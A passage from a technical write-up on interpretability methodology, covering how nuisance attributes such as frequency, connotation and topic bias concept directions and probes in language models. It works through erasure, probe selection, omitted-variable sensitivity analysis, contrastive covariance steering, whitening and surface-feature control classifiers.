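| negative opinion, first person | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| negative opinion, negation | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Erasure removed more than half of the shift in the first three settings, and the AUROC of the standard and erased probes differed by less than 0.01. In Gemma-2-9B, the shift for service fell from 0.63 to 0.14. The erasure did not use the edited texts on which these shifts were measured, so the results are not circular.

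Noise in the erased directions may explain part of what remained. At 90 percent agreement, a training sample of 2,000 texts has about 900 reviews that praise both service and food, but only about 100 that praise the service and criticise the food. The noise variance of the difference between their averages is 2.8 times what it would be with 500 reviews in each group. The logistic regression can then pick up the part of the food vector that the projection missed.

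Balanced training did better than erasure in the same three settings, but the comparison favours balancing because Klein's balanced samples had 2,000 texts, as many as the unbalanced ones. Balancing an unbalanced sample of 2,000 would leave only 400. For the opinion of the service, combining the two methods worked best, probably because erasure removed most of the overlap that balancing leaves.

Klein also tested choosing a better probe from those already trained, a remedy that changes no direction. The usual choice is the probe with the highest AUROC on development data. Klein instead chose the one with the highest AUROC on texts where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. This requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. Each cell gives the average shift over three training samples, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

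| Target and nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best where target and nuisance disagree | The same, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| opinion of service, opinion of food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| negative opinion, first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| negative opinion, negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

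Among standard probes, this rule lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012. When erased probes were available, it always selected one. Klein also tried choosing, from the probes close to the best AUROC, the one whose scores depended least on the nuisance with the target held fixed. This second rule was less reliable and raised the shift for negation in Qwen from 0.04 to 0.07.

The loss in performance can be much larger. In the toxicity setting that Klein left out of the main comparison, choosing by disagreement among probes that read only the last token lowered the shift from 0.67 to 0.09 but also lowered the AUROC by 0.156. Mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people were correlated with toxicity in both the training and test texts, so a probe that did not use them lost useful information.

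Choosing a probe by its performance on texts where the target and nuisance disagree can also favour probes that overcorrect. Suppose the score is T + aN, where the target T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1. When they disagree, a positive case scores 1 and a negative case scores a, a gap of 1 − a. A probe with no nuisance shift (a = 0) has a gap of 1, but one with a shift of −0.5 has a gap of 1.5 and looks better. When the target and nuisance agree, the gap is 1 + a, which is only 0.5 for the overcorrected probe. Comparing the two gaps shows whether the adjustment has gone too far.

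## Nuisances that nobody measured

The adjustments so far all need someone to name and measure a nuisance. In the three-axis example, the gender direction (1, 0.5, 0.3) contains 0.5 of frequency and 0.3 of connotation. Suppose a researcher has good control pairs for frequency but never thinks of connotation. Removing frequency perfectly leaves (1, 0, 0.3).

| | Before | After removing frequency |
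|---|---|---|
| Cosine with gender | 0.864 | 0.958 |
| Cosine with connotation | 0.259 | 0.287 |
| Frequency shift | 0.5 | 0 |
| Connotation shift | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The direction has improved from 30 degrees off the gender axis to 17. But one more unit of connotation still raises a word's score by 0.3 of the gender gap. The cosine with connotation goes up only because the vector is shorter, so the same 0.3 is a larger share of its length. New frequency pairs will score zero on this direction, so testing with them won't detect the remaining 0.3.

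### The omitted-variable formula for directions

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a linear regression, the bias from leaving out a variable equals what Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call the variable's impact multiplied by its imbalance. The impact is how much the outcome changes with the variable. The imbalance is how much the variable differs between treated and untreated cases that are alike on the measured variables.

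The same formula holds for concept directions. Let gᵢ and hᵢ be the gaps of concept pair i in frequency and connotation, and v and w the vectors of the two nuisances:

dᵢ = u + gᵢv + hᵢw + noise

Regressing the differences on the frequency gap and keeping the intercept removes v. What remains, apart from noise, is

u + (h̄ − bḡ)w

where b is the slope from regressing the connotation gaps on the frequency gaps. Here w is the impact and h̄ − bḡ is the imbalance, which is the connotation gap to expect in a pair with no frequency gap. With average gaps of 0.5 for frequency and 0.3 for connotation, the result depends on the slope:

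| Slope b | Connotation left in the direction |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.3 |

Removing frequency therefore reduces the connotation component when bḡ lies between 0 and 2h̄. In this example, the pairs with the rarest female words must also tend to have the largest connotation gaps. If the slope is negative, the adjustment makes the connotation component larger, and a slope above 1.2 leaves a component of the opposite sign that is larger than the original.

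With projection, the result depends on the control pairs instead. Suppose the three axes are orthogonal and the rare words in the control pairs also differ from the common ones by k in connotation. The control pairs' average difference is then v + kw, and projecting it out leaves a connotation component of

(h − kg) / (1 + k²)

Clean control pairs (k = 0) leave the connotation component at 0.3. Control pairs with k = 0.6 remove it entirely, because they mix frequency and connotation in the same proportion as the concept pairs do. With k = −0.6, the component grows to 0.44. Clean pairs remove only the nuisance they were designed to change, but they are still better for diagnosis because a positive result then has only one explanation.

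### When adjustment makes scores worse

Two nuisances can partly cancel, so removing only one can increase the error. If the female words on the list had a connotation gap of −0.3 instead of 0.3, the direction would be (1, 0.5, −0.3). A word that is one unit higher in both rarity and connotation would score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 too high. Removing frequency from the direction would make the same word score 0.3 too low.

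Removing frequency makes the scores worse only if frequency and connotation are positively correlated in the words being scored. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the mean squared error is 0.34 − 0.3ρ before removing frequency and 0.09 after, so leaving frequency in gives better scores only if ρ is above 0.83. If connotation had twice the standard deviation of frequency, a correlation above 0.42 would be enough. Removing a known nuisance is a sensible default, but the correlations between nuisances in the texts to be scored are worth checking.

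Adjustment can also amplify an omitted nuisance without any cancelling. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that adding control variables indiscriminately can create or amplify bias, and their formula shows how amplification works. For a treatment D and an omitted variable Z with impact γ, the bias is

γ × Cov(D, Z) / Var(D)

where D and Z are what is left of the two variables after removing everything the measured controls explain linearly. Suppose a control predicts who gets the treatment but is unrelated to Z and has no effect of its own on the outcome. Including it leaves the covariance unchanged and shrinks the variance of D. If it explains half of that variance, the bias doubles.

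For directions, overlap has the same effect. Take concept pairs that are balanced for frequency, so that the direction is u + hw, and let u and v have cosine r, with w at right angles to both. Projecting out v gives u − rv + hw. The response to connotation is still h, but the response to gender falls from 1 to 1 − r², so the connotation shift rises from h to

h / (1 − r²)

With h = 0.3 and r = 0.5, it rises from 0.3 to 0.4. In Klein's restaurant reviews, projecting food out of the service direction would multiply the shift of any nuisance orthogonal to both by 1.7 to 3.2. This is a strong reason not to project out every measurable attribute. Removing an attribute that overlaps with the concept but adds little error in use may do more harm than leaving it in.

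### How strong an omitted nuisance would have to be

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Someone who knows the subject then has to judge whether such a variable plausibly exists.

Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of people from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government forces and a militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. People injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher on an index of attitudes towards peace, which runs from 0 to 1, than uninjured people of the same village and gender. This difference might reflect where people lived, if those in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. Suppose the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre. To account for the whole estimate, people there would have to score about 0.4 higher on the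 index, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. That seems a lot for small villages whose centres are much like their outskirts.

Most omitted variables have no natural unit, so Cinelli and Hazlett measure their strength by the share of variance they explain beyond what the measured variables already explain. They summarise a result by its robustness value:

RV = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], with f = t / √df

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. For Darfur, t = 4.18 and df = 783, which gives 13.9 percent. An omitted variable that explained 13.9 percent of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes could reduce the estimate to zero. One that explained 7.6 percent of each could make the estimate no longer significant at the 5 percent level. If the variable explained all the remaining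 variance in attitudes, it would need to explain only 2.2 percent of the remaining variance in injury to reduce the estimate to zero.

One can judge whether 13.9 percent is large by comparing it with a measured variable. The militia targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the most important visible characteristic in determining who was harmed within a village. A variable as strong as gender would at most reduce the estimate to 77 percent of its size. A variable three times as strong would reduce it to 32 percent, and the estimate would no longer be significant.

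The comparison has to use the right measure of strength. Cinelli and Hazlett show that informal comparisons with measured variables can mislead, because the omitted variable also distorts the estimated strength of the measured ones. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness if the measured controls are correlated with the omitted variable. Word attributes, such as frequency and formality, are often correlated in this way. Sensitivity analysis also extends beyond linear regression. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues derive bounds for a broad class of causal quantities, including average treatment effects.

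### What carries over to concept directions

The robustness value applies directly when the scores from a concept direction are the outcome of a regression. Suppose a researcher scores texts from two newspapers on the gender direction and finds a difference with t = 4. The robustness value is 18 percent with 400 degrees of freedom but only 3.9 percent with 10,000, because the same t-value then comes from a much smaller effect relative to the variation in scores. Collecting more texts reduces sampling error but not the bias from an omitted nuisance, so a weak nuisance could explain a highly significant difference in a very large corpus.

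The product form is even easier to use. If one newspaper scores 0.2 of the concept gap higher than the other, an omitted nuisance could explain the difference if

nuisance shift × difference in the nuisance between the newspapers = 0.2

A shift of 0.4 would require a difference of half a unit, and a shift of 0.2 would require a difference of one unit. We can again compare this with a measured nuisance. If the frequency shift is 0.5 and the newspapers differ by 0.1 units of log frequency, frequency contributes 0.05, so an omitted nuisance would have to contribute 0.2, four times as much. We don't need a unit for the omitted nuisance, because the comparison uses only the product of shift and difference. But the comparison is persuasive only if frequency was one of the strongest candidate nuisances.

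The researcher can also consider omitted nuisances together instead of one by one. In a regression, we can combine any number of omitted variables into a single variable with the same total effect. Cinelli and Hazlett use this to bound the bias that the omitted variables jointly cause, even if some act nonlinearly. In a concept direction, the omitted nuisances likewise add up to one vector, q = Σ hⱼwⱼ, and the direction is u + q.

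In a regression, an omitted variable can explain at most all of the remaining variance in the outcome, which limits its impact. Averaging concept pairs provides no such limit, because a connotation gap that is the same in every pair adds nothing to the variation between pairs, whether the gap is 0.3 or 3. Any upper limit on q therefore has to come from control pairs or from knowledge of the words.

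### Leaving one measured nuisance out

One way to estimate how well an adjustment handles nuisances that nobody thought of is to treat a known nuisance as if it were unknown.

1. Adjust the concept direction for every measured nuisance except one, such as suffixes.
2. Score held-out control pairs for suffixes on the direction before and after this adjustment.
3. Repeat with each of the other nuisances left out in turn.

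If the suffix shift drops from 0.4 to 0.1 even though no step targeted suffixes, adjusting for the other nuisances has also removed most of the suffix effect. If it stays at 0.4, there is no reason to expect the adjustment to remove unlisted nuisances. Statisticians calibrate sensitivity analyses in a similar way, by dropping a measured variable from a regression and seeing how far the estimate moves.

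The outcome depends partly on the angle between the nuisance vectors. Suppose the frequency and connotation vectors are both at right angles to gender and have cosine s with each other, and the concept pairs have a frequency gap of g = 0.5 and a connotation gap of h = 0.3. The connotation shift is then h + gs before projecting out frequency and h(1 − s²) after it.

| Cosine of frequency and connotation | Connotation shift before | Connotation shift after |
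|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the last row, connotation causes a shift of only 0.05 before the direction is adjusted to remove frequency, and a shift more than four times as large afterwards. A researcher who tested connotation only before the adjustment would miss the larger shift. Nuisances that passed the first test therefore need testing again after each adjustment.

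The test should leave out closely related nuisances together. Rare words tend to split into more tokens, so adjusting for the number of tokens removes some of the effect of frequency. If the test leaves out only frequency, the result will look better than it would for a nuisance with no such stand-in. Even with this precaution, the results are probably too optimistic, because people tend to measure attributes that are easy to name and count. Connotation is harder to count than frequency, and nuisances that nobody has thought of may be even harder to count.

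Klein's Amazon reviews would allow a small version of the test, since negation and the first person are both nuisances for sentiment. One could erase negation from a sentiment probe and then score the first-person edits.

### Contrastive covariance steering

Some methods try to remove nuisances without labels for them. These methods need other information to tell a nuisance from the concept. Each method works only for nuisances that differ from the concept in the way the method assumes.

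Xenos and colleagues use texts labelled for several other concepts. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, rests on the idea that topic, style and length vary within every class of texts, whereas the target concept mainly sets one class apart. It has four steps:

1. Average the model's internal vectors for each class, and take the mean of these averages as the centre. Let δ be the target class's average minus the centre.
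2. For each class c, compute the scatter matrix S_c, the average of (x − centre)(x − centre)ᵀ over its texts. Along any direction, it gives the mean squared distance of the class's texts from the centre.
3. Compute A = S_target − r × (average S_c of the other classes), where r sets the size of the penalty.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues and project δ onto the space they span. The result is the steering vector.

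The projection keeps directions along which the target texts lie far from the centre but the other texts do not. If all classes vary about equally along a topic direction, the subtraction in step 3 removes most of that direction's weight.

The earlier experiment with a planted topic tests this directly. Its plain steering vector is δ without the projection, and its "oracle" uses topic labels to remove the topic direction from δ.

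| Steering vector under topic skew | Cosine with the topic direction | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| contrastive covariance steering | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| oracle | 0 by construction | 0.583 |

The projection closed 86 percent of the gap between the plain vector and the oracle without using any topic labels. It kept 88 percent of the score the method reached with natural topic proportions, while the plain vector kept 54 percent. Little of the planted topic direction was left (cosine 0.071), so the remaining loss may have another cause, such as the narrower range of example texts.

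The method also beat six other steering methods in all 12 comparisons, across three language models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, which tests steering towards many concepts, it scored 75 to 151 percent higher than the difference of means. A language model did most of the scoring, but 23 people who rated 296 of the AxBench responses ranked the five methods they saw in the same order. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better on AxBench, scoring 0.97 against the method's 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B.

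Steering improved, but these results don't show that removing nuisances was the reason. One example suggests that it can be. For a concept described as date-related programming terms, the words that scored highest on the difference of means in Qwen3-8B were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". The top scorers on the projected vector were pieces of code for handling dates and times.

The planted topic was a favourable case if the other classes also contained texts on that topic. Suppose a nuisance occurs in a share p of the target texts and a share q of the others, and there are many classes, so that the centre also has a share of about q. Along the nuisance direction, A then has the value

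p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² − rq(1 − q)

For p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, this is 0.58 − 0.16r, which is negative once r exceeds 3.6. For q = 0, it is 0.9 however large r is. The method therefore fails for a nuisance found only in the target texts. For instance, if all examples of one concept came from a website with its own layout, the layout would look like part of the concept.

The first case also shows that the choice of r matters. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept by cross-validation on steering scores. Using k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept lowered the AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19, although the method still beat all the other methods in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

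If the other classes include concepts similar to the target, such as contempt when the target is anger, the penalty can also remove meaning that they share with the target. On 20 AxBench concepts, using 5 to 10 other classes gave most of the benefit, and the score peaked at 20 classes and was lower at 50. Adding classes covers more nuisances, but it also adds noise and more concepts similar to the target.

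For the gender direction, Park and colleagues' other word lists could serve as the other classes. The 0.3 of connotation would shrink only if the words on those lists also varied in connotation. The frequent⇒infrequent list would help because its pairs, such as "bad" and "terrible", differ in connotation as well as frequency, which also makes it a poor frequency control.

### Whitening before training a probe

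Whitening needs no labels for nuisances or for other concepts. Holstege and colleagues explain why it can help a classifier. Regularised logistic regression penalises large weights, and a direction along which the data vary widely needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score. In whitened coordinates, the penalty is proportional to

Σ vₖ² / λₖ

where vₖ is the weight on axis k and λₖ the variance of the original data along that axis. If a nuisance has a variance of 25 and the target a variance of 1, the same contribution to the score costs only one twenty-fifth as much when it comes from the nuisance. Whitening makes all the variances equal, which removes this advantage.

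The earlier table for generated data showed how well this can work when there is little noise. Holstege and colleagues also tried three standard datasets in which a nuisance is correlated with the target. They measured accuracy in the worst group, where each group is a combination of target and nuisance, such as water birds photographed on land.

| Dataset | Target | Nuisance | Effect of whitening on worst-group accuracy |
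|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 13.5 points higher |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | significantly higher |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | negation words | no significant change |

On Waterbirds, whitening also improved a probe trained on a sample balanced for both attributes, so it can help even when the nuisance is known.

The method assumes that nuisances vary more than the concept does, but Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true. They suggest that negation may not have such high variance, and that a classifier may need negation words to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. The original penalty gives no advantage to a subtle, low-variance nuisance, so removing the penalty's bias towards high-variance features does not reduce that nuisance's influence.

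When the direction is a mean difference, whitening can make a subtle nuisance worse. The causal inner product, which amounts to whitening, shrinks the shift of a nuisance that varies more than gender across the vocabulary, as in the earlier frequency example, but enlarges the shift of one that varies less. If connotation were independent of gender and had a quarter of gender's variance, the connotation shift would rise from 0.3 to 1.2. Nuisances that vary less than the target are probably rare across a whole vocabulary, but it is much less safe to assume so in a set of texts with equal numbers of each class, because the target varies a great deal there.

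### A classifier built from surface features

An alternative to changing the direction is to measure how well the two sides of the data can be told apart without using the model. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses this control to study whether a language model saw a benchmark's test questions during training. A probe that separates suspected training texts from other texts might detect familiarity, but it might also detect any other difference between the two sets.

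Braun therefore trains the strongest classifier possible on features that do not depend on what the tested model has memorised. These features include text length, the share of digits and punctuation, short sequences of characters, averaged word vectors from before the model's first layer, and word probabilities from an unrelated model. On WikiMIA, a dataset whose two halves come from before and after a cutoff date, this classifier reached an accuracy of about 0.86, so a probe's success there is weak evidence that it detects memorisation. On training and validation texts from the Pile, a large text collection, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

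Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's is an unreliable control, because a weak classifier can make the probe appear to detect more than surface features. In simulations with no familiarity to detect, the largest difference across layers gave a false positive in 3 percent of cases with 96 surface features and in 99 percent with 1,200. The larger classifier had more weights to estimate from the same data, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which widened the difference.

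Braun compares the probe's accuracy between layers, so that the surface classifier's accuracy cancels, and also subtracts a baseline computed from two groups of reference texts that differ on the surface but that the model supposedly never saw. The baseline is itself noisy. On models deliberately trained on test questions, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution used for the significance test. Including this noise raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Similarly, a confidence interval for any adjusted concept direction will be too narrow if it is computed as if the estimated nuisance direction were exact. Re-estimating the nuisance direction in every bootstrap sample (a random redraw of the control pairs) includes the error of that estimate in the interval.

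The wording of a request usually shows whether it is harmful, so a classifier with access to the words will separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. This separation isn't evidence of a nuisance. Braun's setting mostly avoids the problem because a text doesn't state whether a model has seen it. For concept directions, the classifier's features have to leave out the concept itself, which limits the control to attributes like length, punctuation and word frequency. If these alone separate the two sides, their weights in the classifier can help us choose which control pairs to write next.

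This control works best for large sets of texts. With only 11 word pairs, guessing which word is the female one gets at least 9 right about 3 percent of the time, so only a very consistent difference would stand out. Braun also notes that the control covers only the features the researcher has declared. A classifier that uses only the length, spelling and frequency of words would miss differences in connotation. Adding people's ratings of each word's tone would catch them, but someone would first have to suspect that tone matters.
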